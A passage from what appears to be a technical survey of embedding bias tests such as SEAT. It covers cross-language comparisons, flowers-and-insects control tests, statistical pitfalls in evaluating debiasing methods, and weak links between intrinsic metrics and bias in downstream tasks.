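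Translated lists allow a sharper test, because each target in one language has a counterpart in the other:

1. Standardise the scores s(w) within each language by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
2. For each pair of counterparts, subtract the second language's standardised score from the first's.
3. Average these differences over X and subtract their average over Y. The result equals the gap between the two effect sizes.
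4. Shuffle the pairs between X and Y and recalculate, as in the ordinary permutation test.

If the scores of N targets in the two languages have a correlation of r, the gap between the two effect sizes varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(8(1 − r)/N). For sixteen names, this is 0.71 when r is 0 and 0.32 when r is 0.8. A gap of 0.8 would then be significant at the 0.05 level only if r is about 0.67 or higher.

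### Five explanations for a real gap

| Explanation | What would help to separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| The texts in the two languages contain different associations | The gap also appears in other models and with other word lists |
| The model represents one language poorly | The control test is weak there too, and a model built for that language does better |
| One word list is worse | The result changes when one list is replaced or borrowed from the other language |
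| The tokeniser splits more words in one language | The gap shrinks among words that stay whole in both |
| The vectors have a different geometry | The gap changes after whitening within each language |

Differences in the amount of training text can also distort comparisons between languages. Lauscher and Glavaš found low average effects in Turkish (0.88) and Croatian (0.81) and suggested that these languages' small Wikipedias contain fewer biased statements. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño later trained static vectors on about 1.8 billion words of web text in each of nine languages. Using translated lists, they found the association between flowers and pleasantness strongest in Turkish (1.5) and weakest in Russian (0.4). Such a large change suggests that the ranking is not a fixed property of the languages. Corpus size may not explain the change, however, because the two studies also used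 different kinds of text and training methods.

### Mixing two languages in one test

Lauscher and Glavaš also ran tests with the targets in one language and the attributes in another. They first used translations of 5,000 frequent English words to rotate one language's vectors into line with the other's, because static vectors trained separately have unrelated directions. A rotation leaves every cosine within a language unchanged, so only the mixed tests add new information.

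Lauscher and Glavaš concluded that when the targets are in one language and the attributes in another, the result usually falls between the results for the two languages separately. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found no such pattern, but they kept targets and attributes in the same language after aligning the vectors, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

The individual mixed results are more useful than the general rule because they can show which list is causing a problem. The test of mental and physical illness gave −0.40 in Croatian and between 0.82 and 1.73 in the other six languages. The table shows the results when one of this test's lists came from another language. Its "time words" are the words for temporary and permanent.

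| Other language | Croatian illness words, other language's time words | Other language's illness words, Croatian time words |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.54 | −0.59 |
| German | 1.89 | −1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.87 | −1.34 |
| Italian | 0.96 | −1.63 |
| Russian | 1.73 | −0.84 |
| Turkish | 1.59 | −1.80 |

The Croatian illness words give normal results with every other language's time words, while the Croatian time words reverse the result for every other language. The problem is almost certainly in the Croatian time words or their vectors, and could come from a bad translation or from accidentally swapping the two lists. The −0.40 is not evidence of how Croatian texts describe illness. Averaging the mixed results would hide this problem. For German and Croatian, the two mixed results average 0.25, which falls between the separate results of 0.82 and −0.40, but neither mixed result is close to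 0.25.

The same method suggests that the German gender terms are probably partly responsible for the weak German result for mathematics and the arts (0.46). German mathematics and arts words give 1.51 with English gender terms, but English mathematics and arts words give only 0.34 with German gender terms. The ambiguity of "sie", which means both "she" and "they", may contribute. Grammatical gender may also matter, since the German mathematics words are all feminine, but agreement can distort the cosines only when both lists are in German. If it were the only cause, both mixed tests should give a strong effect.

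Turkish had an effect size of −0.88 on the test for mathematics and the arts and 1.72 on the test for science and the arts. These nearly identical tests also gave conflicting results for BERT and GPT in 2019. The two Turkish scores differ by 2.60, more than any two languages differ on either test, so a researcher who ran only one test would have put Turkish at the wrong end of the ranking for the other.

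Mixed tests are also possible in a multilingual model such as XLM-R. They need no rotation because one network produces all the vectors. However, languages can occupy separate regions of the model's space, so the researcher should first check that flowers in one language are closer to pleasant words in the other than insects are.

### Weaker associations in multilingual models

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño compared 16 types of embedding in nine languages to find out how multilingual training affects these associations. They used only the two non-social tests because they assumed that people everywhere prefer flowers to insects and instruments to weapons, so any difference between languages would need explaining. The table shows effect sizes for the flowers and insects test, using the original word list for English and translated lists for the other languages.

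| Vectors | English | Arabic | German | Spanish | Italian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, one language, equal amounts of text | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Static, nine languages trained together on the same text | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| BERT for one language, layer 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| mBERT, layer 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
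| XLM-R, layer 0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The average over these six languages falls from 1.15 in the first row to 0.87, 0.62, 0.18 and 0.07 in the rows below. Some of the multilingual models' effects are negative, which means insects were closer than flowers to pleasant words, but the intervals are wide. The clearest reversal in the table, for Arabic in XLM-R, has an interval from −1.1 to 0.4, so it is compatible with no association.

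Poor knowledge of a language can't be the main cause of the drop, because XLM-R shows no association in English either. Much of the drop also appears in monolingual BERT models. Testing words without sentences may work poorly for contextual models in any language.

The evidence that multilingual training itself weakens associations is less strong than it appears in the last two rows, because mBERT and the one-language BERTs also differ in vocabulary and training text. The static vectors in the first two rows are a fairer comparison because they come from the same text and the same method. For these vectors, the drop is smaller and not statistically significant.

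Levy, John and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of control for contextual models in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*. They pretrained some BERT models on Wikipedia articles in one language and others on articles in five, including a five-language model trained on no more text than a one-language model. They then trained each model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and measured how its judgements changed with the group mentioned. Multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect on bias, while training on several languages for the sentiment task tended to increase it. These results count against a general rule that multilingual models are less biased, but they don't rule out a smaller d, because the study measured sentiment judgements rather than cosines.

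### Does the shape of the space explain it?

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found that the imbalance in word counts explained almost nothing. They also tested a second possible cause, a difference in shape between the languages' vector spaces.

Two spaces have the same shape, or are isomorphic, if the distances between words in one match the distances between their counterparts in the other. For example, if "rose" is close to "tulip" and far from "prison" in English, the same should be true of their Spanish translations. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the largest difference between corresponding distances that remains after the two sets of points are matched as well as possible. It is 0 when the shapes are identical.

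Effect sizes tended to be lower in languages whose embedding space differed more from the English one, but the connection was weak. The correlation was −0.29 for flowers and insects, and differences in shape explained at most about 10% of the variance. Spanish went against this tendency. In one set of aligned static vectors, it had a large distance from English (1.95) and an effect size of 1.3, while in mBERT's layer 0 it had a much smaller distance (0.56) and an effect size of 0.1. Distance from English also cannot explain why the effect size for English itself drops to 0.0 in XLM-R.

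### Turkish and Thai in one-language models

To check directly whether a multilingual model represents a language badly, researchers can replace it with a model built for that language alone. Mukherjee and colleagues did this using DistilmBERT (a smaller version of mBERT) and separate BERT models for several languages.

| Language and test | DistilmBERT | Model for that language |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish, flowers/insects | 0.08 | 0.69 |
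| Turkish, instruments/weapons | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Chinese, flowers/insects | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Chinese, instruments/weapons | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Thai, flowers/insects | 1.06 | −0.63 |

In Turkish, both associations were absent from the multilingual model and significant in the Turkish one. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño used different models and extracted vectors differently, but found the same pattern for flowers and insects, with effect sizes of 0.2 in mBERT and 0.8 in a Turkish BERT. This is good evidence that the multilingual models fail to capture some associations present in Turkish texts. A low Turkish score for gender in DistilmBERT would therefore be more likely to reflect a limitation of the model than a weak association in Turkish texts.

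Monolingual models are not always more sensitive than multilingual ones. In Chinese, the two models agree closely. For Punjabi and Telugu, the multilingual model generally gave larger effects than the models built for those languages. Results on some of the new social tests also depended on the choice of multilingual model. In DistilmBERT, most languages showed no significant link between offensive words and gender, but in XLM-R the significant results mostly linked offensive words with men.

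Thai is the hardest case to interpret, because the two models gave significant results in opposite directions. Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation, that Thais eat some insects, is based on a web search and one annotator.

The word list is another reason to doubt that food explains the result. The English list it was translated from includes crickets and locusts, but also fleas, bedbugs, maggots, cockroaches and mosquitoes. If food is the explanation, the edible insects should score well and the household pests should not. Publishing s(w) for each insect would test this. Running the instruments and weapons test on the same Thai model would also help. If that result is reversed too, food can't be the explanation, and the model or the extraction method is probably the cause.

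The multilingual model's effect size of 1.06 isn't necessarily a better guide to Thai opinion, because the model may have learned the association from text in other languages. Until someone runs these checks, the disagreement between the models is a reason not to treat either model's social scores as facts about Thai culture.

Even a gap between languages that comes from the texts may not reflect a culture shared by all speakers of a language. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested six models on Reddit posts in four languages. The score measures how consistently a model picks the same one of two answers, regardless of which answer it is. It averaged 0.250 for English and 0.319 for German, but within English it was 0.220 for posts from Canadian communities and 0.279 for posts from Australian ones. The gap between the two countries was nearly as large as the gap between the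 two languages. Sun notes that the posts also differ in topic and wording, so neither gap isolates the effect of language or country.

### The control test as a rule

These results suggest that if a model doesn't place flowers closer than insects to pleasant words in a language, a near-zero result on a social test in that language is weak evidence that the model lacks social bias. The method has missed an obvious association, so it could easily miss a weaker one.

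A failed control casts less doubt on a large social effect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DistilmBERT significantly associated immigrants with disrespectful words in Turkish, the language in which it failed both controls. The model represents the two lists of words differently, but the difference could come from the words' frequency or how the tokeniser splits them. The result needs to be confirmed in a model that passes the controls.

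The best evidence for the rule comes from Konkani, an official language of Goa, India. In *AmchiBias*, Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026) wrote 313 sentence pairs that differ only in the social group they mention, such as "Many Chardo own ancestral houses" and the same sentence about the Gaudas, another caste. They counted how often a masked model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability and, as a control, how often it gave a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one. Guessing would give 50% on either measure.

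| Model | Konkani: prefers meaningful sentence | Konkani: prefers stereotype | English: prefers stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 43.5% | 50.5% | 53.4% |
| XLM-R | 52.7% | 53.4% | 61.0% |
| MuRIL | 79.9% | 50.2% | 62.3% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 83.1% | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 91.4% | 49.2% | 62.3% |

In Konkani, all five models have bias scores near 50%, the score of a perfectly fair model. But mBERT and XLM-R fail the control, which tests whether a model can distinguish sense from nonsense in the language, so their scores are what guessing would produce. The other three models, built for Indian languages, pass it.

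In a second example, *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked four chat models to choose the most typical of several completions, one of which was a stereotype. On artificial items written for each language, the models chose the stereotype 0% of the time in Swahili and 0% to 6% of the time in Yoruba. Basu and Chakraborty attribute these low rates to limited language ability rather than reduced bias.

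Misunderstanding probably explains the low rates in part, but the evidence is mixed. The same models chose stereotypes about as often in Swahili and Yoruba as in English when the items were translations, with differences of at most 0.08, so they evidently understood a good deal. English rates were also low on the artificial items, at 3% to 16%. A model that guessed among three options would choose the stereotype about a third of the time, rather than never. Counting how often the models chose the unrelated option would help show whether they misunderstood the items or avoided the stereotype.

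On some measures, a model can show more bias in a language it handles poorly. Levy and colleagues found that Hebrew had the weakest results of their five languages on an ordinary sentiment test but the largest differences in predicted sentiment between racial groups, about 0.13 with mBERT compared with 0.03 in English. Their measure records how much predictions vary, so errors can raise it. They therefore compared languages only after grouping them by performance on the ordinary task. SEAT divides by the variation between scores, so random errors tend to pull d toward zero instead, but the same grouping would suit it as well.

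### When passing the control is not enough

The control is an easier test than most social ones, partly because its lists are longer. With 25 words per group, an effect of 0.47 is significant, while a test with eight names per group needs 0.82. A method could therefore pass the control at 0.5 and miss a gender association of the same size.

Second, noise does more harm to a weak association than to a strong one. A poor representation of the language adds noise to the denominator of d, just as variation from context does in CEAT. Here are two made-up associations, both with a standard deviation of 0.02 within the groups before any noise:

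| Association | Gap between group means | d without noise | d with noise (standard deviation 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | 0.06 | 1.66 | 1.11 |
| Gender and careers | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

With noise, the control still passes by a wide margin, but the gender effect has halved and is no longer significant with eight names per group. Dividing the social effect by the control effect doesn't correct for language ability, because the noise lowers the two by different proportions.

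The control also shares few or no words with the social tests, so it can't detect a bad word list in them. Croatian passed both controls in the study by Lauscher and Glavaš (1.45 and 1.10) despite its faulty time words. The two controls can also disagree. In static vectors from Arabic Wikipedia, España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found an effect size of 0.1 for flowers and insects but 1.0 for instruments and weapons. The vectors lacked 14 of the words for the first test and 6 for the second, which may explain the difference. Running both controls and counting the missing words would reveal such a problem.

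A model can also handle a language well without having learned about the social groups in the test. IndicBERT-v2 ranked the meaningful Konkani sentence higher 91.4% of the time but the stereotype higher only 49.2% of the time. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that the Indian models lack knowledge of Goan culture. This explanation fits the English results, in which MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 showed much more bias about groups known across India, such as Hindus and Catholics, than about groups known only in Goa.

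But the models show some clear preferences despite the average of 49.2%. In Konkani, IndicBERT-v2 chose the stereotype in 65.5% of the pairs about occupations and only 33.3% of those about language groups, both significantly different from 50%. MuRIL did the opposite, with 34.5% and 69.7%. Because the two models have opposite preferences, these results are poor evidence of real cultural knowledge.

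Barbosa and colleagues also argue that tokenisation doesn't explain the low Konkani scores, because models that split the group names less did not show more bias in Konkani. That comparison has only five models, and one of them, IndicBERT-v1, drops vowel signs from Konkani words, including the name for fishermen. Despite this, it passes the language control at 83.1%. It would be more informative to test the social words themselves, for example by checking whether the model places each group's name closer to related words than to unrelated ones.

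### The same average from different words

Even if the model passes both controls and the lists are sound, the lower score may not mean less bias, because the test may be measuring different associations in the two languages. Two versions of a test are comparable only if they measure the same thing, a requirement psychologists call measurement invariance.

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten open generative models on 362 English items and their translations into seven languages. Each item had a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and the score showed which one the model assigned a higher probability, with 0.5 as neutral. The average score fell from 0.536 in English to between 0.505 and 0.528 in the other languages, and every model scored lower in every translation than in English.

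Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, to see how much of the drop might come from wording. Hindi, Korean and Swahili fell clearly further than the reworded English. The drop for Spanish was no larger than rewording could produce. The drop beyond rewording was 0.018 for translations that fully preserved the contrast and 0.020 for all translations, so bad translations were not the main cause.

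The more important result is that an item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. The translated scores were generally about as far from 0.5 as the English ones, so the models still preferred some continuations over others. However, these preferences differed from the English ones and cancelled out more in the average.

Unreliable measurement within each language could also produce a low correlation, so Kumar reworded the translated items in Hindi and Spanish. Scores before and after rewording correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. These figures somewhat overstate the reliability, because the rewordings changed little and kept the words that distinguished the two continuations. They still suggest that the models' preferences in Hindi are fairly stable and mostly different from their preferences in English.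 Kumar can't tell whether the models have different associations in Hindi or translation changed what the items express.

The same check works for SEAT. A researcher can correlate s(w) for the English targets with s(w) for their translations and compare that with the correlation between two sets of English templates. If the scores agree across templates but not across languages, a d of 0.9 in one language and 0.1 in the other shouldn't be read as different amounts of the same bias.

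## Comparing a model before and after debiasing

Researchers now use SEAT mostly to judge debiasing methods, which change a model to weaken its social associations. They usually run six gender tests and average the absolute values of the effect sizes. Then they debias the model, run the tests again and report a lower average as less bias. But the average can also fall because of noise, the extra training, or changes to the vectors that leave the association in place.

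Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, used this procedure on four methods:

- **Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA)** swaps words such as "he" and "she" in a body of text and trains the model further on the result.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network during training. As a debiasing method, it means training the model further with more dropout than usual.
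- **Iterative nullspace projection (INLP)** trains a classifier to detect gender in the vectors, removes the directions the classifier relied on, and repeats.
- **SentenceDebias** finds the main directions in which sentence vectors move when "he" becomes "she", and subtracts them.

### What the average hides

The table shows their effect sizes for BERT and GPT-2. "Terms" are words such as "son" and "daughter". The last column averages the same six numbers with their signs kept.

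| Model | Careers, names | Careers, terms | Maths, terms | Maths, names | Science, terms | Science, names | Absolute average | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.93 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| BERT + CDA | 0.85 | 0.19 | −0.28 | 1.34 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BERT + dropout | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| BERT + INLP | 0.32 | −0.35 | −0.26 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
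| BERT + SentenceDebias | 0.35 | −0.30 | −0.63 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.22 | −0.29 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| GPT-2 + CDA | 0.16 | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 + dropout | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

SentenceDebias lowered BERT's average absolute effect size from 0.62 to 0.43. The average doesn't show that the effect size on the mathematics test with terms moved from −0.12 to −0.63, further from zero and against the stereotype.

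INLP has the best score for BERT, 0.20. Its positive and negative effects cancel almost exactly, as they might if only noise remained. The average of absolute effect sizes can't show this cancellation. With eight words per group, chance alone keeps that average near 0.40, so even a perfectly successful method could score 0.40.

SEAT can produce lower scores than that because the men's and women's names appear in the same templates. Differences between templates enlarge the denominator of d but add almost nothing to the gap between the groups. This may be why GPT-2 scores only 0.11 before any debiasing. None of its six effects is significant, which Meade and colleagues take as a reason to doubt SEAT's reliability. All four methods raised GPT-2's score, which isn't surprising given how little room it had to fall.

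SEAT also can't assess a fifth method in the survey, Self-Debias, because it changes how a model chooses words when generating text but doesn't change the model's vectors. Self-Debias did best overall on the survey's other bias benchmarks.

### The effect of the extra training

In the last two rows of the table, the effect sizes for GPT-2 after CDA and after dropout differ by no more than about 0.03 on any test, even though only CDA swaps gendered words. Both methods train the model further on English Wikipedia, so that training is the most likely cause of the rise from 0.11 to 0.48.

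The race and religion results support this explanation. GPT-2's race score fell from 0.45 to 0.14 with CDA and 0.16 with dropout, and its religion score fell from 0.38 to 0.14 with CDA and 0.13 with dropout. Dropout uses no list of gendered, racial or religious words, but by these scores it made GPT-2 more biased about gender and less biased about race and religion. Training GPT-2 on the same Wikipedia text without either method would have shown how much of each change was due to the text.

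Fine-tuning can lower a model's SEAT effect sizes even without debiasing. *GRADIEND* includes an experiment that fine-tuned models on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles. RoBERTa's average SEAT effect size fell from 0.628 to 0.095, although it had not been debiased. It answered 63.46% of the puzzles correctly, as did many other models in the experiment, while a few scored 36.54%. These two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that each of these models gave the same answer to every puzzle. If so, the fine-tuning taught RoBERTa nothing useful about pronouns, and the drop to 0.095 is poor evidence that it became fairer.

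### The Maltese study

Galea and Borg tested four debiasing methods on two English models and two Maltese ones. The Maltese models are BERTu and mBERTu, which is mBERT with further training on Maltese. The methods were CDA, dropout, GuiDebias and Auto-Debias. GuiDebias fine-tunes a model to reduce gender bias while preserving its language ability. Auto-Debias searches for prompts that reveal a bias, then trains the model to respond to them more evenly.

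They also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely, so 50 is neutral. Each cell below gives the average SEAT score, followed by the CrowS-Pairs score in brackets. For GuiDebias in Maltese, the table uses the results from the manually checked data.

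| Model | Before | CDA | Dropout | GuiDebias | Auto-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 (60.50) | 0.752 (55.60) | 0.538 (57.15) | 0.543 (53.08) | 0.772 (54.05) |
| mBERT | 1.030 (52.53) | 0.563 (50.72) | 0.314 (46.88) | 0.367 (46.46) | 0.828 (57.36) |
| BERTu | 0.530 (55.40) | 0.460 (49.19) | 0.737 (53.92) | 0.529 (55.46) | 0.495 (52.78) |
| mBERTu | 0.540 (51.20) | 0.462 (48.83) | 0.345 (50.16) | 0.281 (53.31) | 0.341 (54.56) |

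The paper describes the SEAT column as an average over six tests but doesn't specify whether it averages absolute values. At least for BERT it does, because the reported 0.620 equals, to three decimals, the average absolute effect size in the survey by Meade and colleagues. The signed average of those six effects would be 0.579.

The two measures disagree even before debiasing. By SEAT, mBERT is much more biased than BERT, but by CrowS-Pairs it is much less biased. Galea and Borg conclude that models for one language are more biased than multilingual ones, but this rests on CrowS-Pairs alone, since the two Maltese models have almost the same SEAT score. The SEAT files cover only gender bias, while the CrowS-Pairs dataset covers nine kinds of bias. A CrowS-Pairs score near 50 can also reflect poor knowledge of the language rather than a lack of bias, as it did for some models in Konkani.

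Galea and Borg write that both scores fell for the English and Maltese models after CDA, but their table shows BERT's SEAT score rising from 0.620 to 0.752. Meade and colleagues found a similar rise, to 0.722, so the figure in the table is probably not a misprint. The results for dropout are less consistent. From the same starting score, it lowered BERT's score to 0.538 in Galea and Borg's study and raised it to 0.765 in Meade and colleagues'. The studies used different amounts of text, and Galea and Borg tried several dropout rates, so the same method can raise or lower the score depending on how it is applied.

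Dropout also raised BERTu's SEAT score from 0.530 to 0.737, while its CrowS-Pairs score fell from 55.40 to 53.92. Galea and Borg describe this as a rise in implicit bias and a slight fall in explicit bias, but noise could explain both changes. The English CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs, so a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A Maltese set of similar size would be no more precise.

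CrowS-Pairs scores can also fall too far below 50. Dropout took mBERT from 52.53 to 46.88, which the paper counts as an improvement, although the new score is further from 50. If bias on CrowS-Pairs means distance from 50, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT agree on the direction of change in only 7 of the table's 16 comparisons, so which method looks best depends largely on the measure. Galea and Borg name CDA as the best method for Maltese and say that GuiDebias increased bias in both Maltese models, yet GuiDebias produced the lowest SEAT score for mBERTu.

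They also plotted some of the vectors in two dimensions. After CDA, the masculine and feminine Maltese words for "doctor" were still far apart in BERTu, and professional adjectives were still closer to the masculine one. Such plots distort distances, and the two words also differ in grammatical gender, but the plot gives little reason to think the fall from 0.530 to 0.460 is a real improvement.

### How large a change has to be

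Chance alone can produce most of the changes in the Maltese study. For six independent tests with eight words per group and no association, the average absolute effect size has a standard deviation of about 0.12. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a change must reach about 0.34 to be significant at the 0.05 level. This threshold is rough because the six tests share words, which makes the average noisier, and the same names are used before and after debiasing, which makes the difference less noisy.

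Only three changes in the table are larger than 0.34, and all three are decreases in mBERT. These may be real, but each came with further training on English text, which could have changed the English vectors of a model built for 104 languages. The decrease from 1.030 to 0.314 is therefore not yet evidence that dropout removes gender bias.

*GRADIEND* gives a more direct estimate of the uncertainty. It draws 1,000 bootstrap samples and reports their mean with a 95% confidence interval. The results for BERT include a version that the method deliberately biased toward women:

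| Version of BERT | Average SEAT score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 ± 0.29 |
| Debiased with GRADIEND | 0.51 ± 0.19 |
| Deliberately biased toward women | 0.79 ± 0.24 |
| Dropout and INLP together | 0.27 ± 0.12 |

When filling in a missing name, the deliberately biased version assigned about 95% of the probability to women's names, compared with 41% for the original. SEAT still can't clearly distinguish the biased version from the original or the debiased one.

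The paper calls a difference significant only if the two intervals don't overlap, which is too strict. The original model's interval runs from 0.32 to 0.90 and the last version's from 0.15 to 0.39, so they overlap slightly. But if the errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is √(0.29² + 0.12²) = 0.31, so the drop of 0.34 is significant. Bootstrapping the difference directly, with the same words drawn for both models each time, would avoid this problem and usually give a narrower interval.

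The intervals are also unreliable for models with scores near zero, such as GPT-2, because taking absolute values within each bootstrap sample inflates the average. They don't account for differences between training runs either. Even so, the paper found no significant SEAT improvement from any method on race or religion, and concludes that existing methods look less effective once the intervals are included.

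Many papers still report averages without intervals. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, fine-tuned BERT and similar models with extra weight on the sentences the models predicted worst. BERT's gender score was 0.62 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.25 with the new method, a difference just above the rough threshold of 0.34. But they trained each model only once per method, and the next-best method scored 0.27, so the ranking of the top two is unreliable.

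Some of the BERT figures in that paper also need checking. The scores after ordinary fine-tuning are 0.62 for gender, 0.62 for race and 0.49 for religion, the same to two decimals as Meade and colleagues found for BERT with no fine-tuning. On StereoSet, another test of stereotyped completions, all seven of BERT's stereotype scores after training on one dataset are 1.04 times those after training on another. Scores from separate training runs would not normally differ by a constant factor.

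### A lower score with the association intact

Even a large and repeatable fall in d doesn't prove that the association has weakened. Training can make the names within each group less alike, which enlarges the denominator. Here is the earlier example with four names, before and after an imaginary debiasing step:

| Name | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| John | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Paul | 0.04 | −0.01 |
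| Amy | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Lisa | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| **Gap between group means** | **0.06** | **0.06** |
| **Effect size d** | **1.77** | **0.89** |

The men's names lean toward career more than the women's by exactly as much as before, but d has halved. Conversely, a real improvement that halved every score would leave d unchanged, because d doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

Training can also change the vectors of the attribute words but not those of the names. Suppose all vectors have length 1, so that cosines are dot products, and that the average man's name differs from the average woman's by (0.3, 0). If the average career word differs from the average family word by (0.2, 0.1), the gap between the groups is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If training changes the second difference to (0, 0.1), the gap and d both become 0. The names still differ by (0.3, 0), and a career word that training didn't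 change, such as "boss", can still be closer to the men's names. This risk is greatest when the debiasing method uses the same words as the test.

SEAT can also miss a general lean toward one gender. *GRADIEND* ranked the methods on SEAT across seven models, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Versions deliberately biased toward men averaged 0.44, slightly better than the 0.42 of the versions meant to be balanced. This can happen because a lean shared by all the targets cancels out in d. A developer who chose between the two by SEAT alone would have picked the one biased toward men.

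### What a sound comparison needs

The most important addition is a comparison model that gets the same extra training on the same text, without the debiasing step. For CDA, it trains on the original sentences, without the swaps. In the Maltese study, the swaps changed only 17.4% of the sentences, so most of the training text was ordinary Maltese. Both models need several training runs with different random seeds, and the difference between the models should be large compared with the differences between runs of the same model. Settings such as the dropout rate should be chosen on separate data, because picking the setting with the lowest SEAT score favours scores that are low by chance.

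The results should include each test's signed effect size (d), the gap between the group means, and the standard deviation within the groups. If d falls while the gap stays the same, the names' scores have become more spread out, but the association remains. Researchers who still want to average the absolute effect sizes can shuffle the names between the groups many times and recalculate the average each time, which shows what score to expect from a model with no association.

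The same names are scored before and after debiasing, so the paired permutation test for comparing two languages works here too. With sixteen names and a correlation of 0.9 between the two sets of scores, the change in d on a single test has a standard deviation of about 0.22 by chance alone. Even with a correlation this high, a change smaller than about 0.44 would not be significant.

The test should include some names and attribute words that the debiasing method never used. If d falls for "he", "she" and the listed career words but not for new names and career words, the method has changed how the model represents the original test words more than it has changed the model's general associations.

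The flowers and insects control and an ordinary language task should give about the same results before and after debiasing. If a method removes the association between flowers and pleasantness as well as the one between men and careers, it has probably damaged the vectors. In a multilingual model, these checks are necessary in every language of interest, because further training on English can affect the Maltese or Swahili vectors differently from the English ones.

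## Whether the effect size predicts what a model does

People often take a large effect size as a sign that a model will discriminate. That reading combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Here they are for a test of names and careers:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What d contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The model associates men's names with careers more than women's names | A significant d that holds up with other names and templates, in a model that passes the control test | Most of the evidence |
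| The association is a social stereotype | Checks that grammar, word frequency and ordinary meaning don't explain it | Very little, because all of these can produce the same d |
| The model treats men and women differently because of it | Decisions that change when only the person's gender changes, and change less when someone weakens the association | A hypothesis to test |

A model can treat groups unequally for reasons other than the association the test measures. For example, a model trained on a company's past hiring decisions can learn from them to rate women lower, even if its vectors had an effect size (d) of 0 before that training. To show that an association causes unequal treatment, a researcher has to change the association and check whether the treatment changes too.

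### Comparing effect sizes with results in tasks

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, did this with static vectors:

1. Train word2vec or fastText vectors and calculate d. (fastText builds each word's vector partly from its letter sequences.)
2. Strengthen or weaken the association, either by removing some of the training sentences or by moving words in the finished vectors.
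3. Train a task model that uses these vectors but can't change them.
4. Measure the gap between groups in precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).
5. Repeat with many versions of the vectors and correlate the gaps with d.

One task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased model may link "she" to the nurse. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

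The clearest link was in coreference, where word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation but fastText showed none. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation. Recall gaps rose with d when the researchers had moved the finished vectors, but fell with d when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation for gender. One narrow combination of settings did for migrants, but the researchers thought this was probably noise.

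Even before any changes to the vectors, the English detector with fastText was 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while with word2vec it was 4 points less precise.

Later studies of contextual models, all with English tasks, also found weak or inconsistent links. They include *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022), *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), and *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*.

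| Study | Models | Tasks | Link between association and bias in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 19, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 | Detecting toxic comments and hate speech, continuing a text | Correlations with CEAT from −0.42 to 0.67 |
| Delobelle and colleagues | 5, including BERT and mBERT | Predicting a person's occupation from a biography | Mostly negative correlations, shown only in a figure |
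| *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations* | RoBERTa, fine-tuned in several ways | Predicting occupations, coreference | CEAT explains at most 8% of the variation for occupations and 36% for coreference |

These samples are small. Cao and colleagues had to leave seven models out of the text-continuation task, and with the remaining twelve models, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Only one of their twelve correlations with CEAT, the 0.67, is that large. With the five models in the study by Delobelle and colleagues, the threshold is 0.88.

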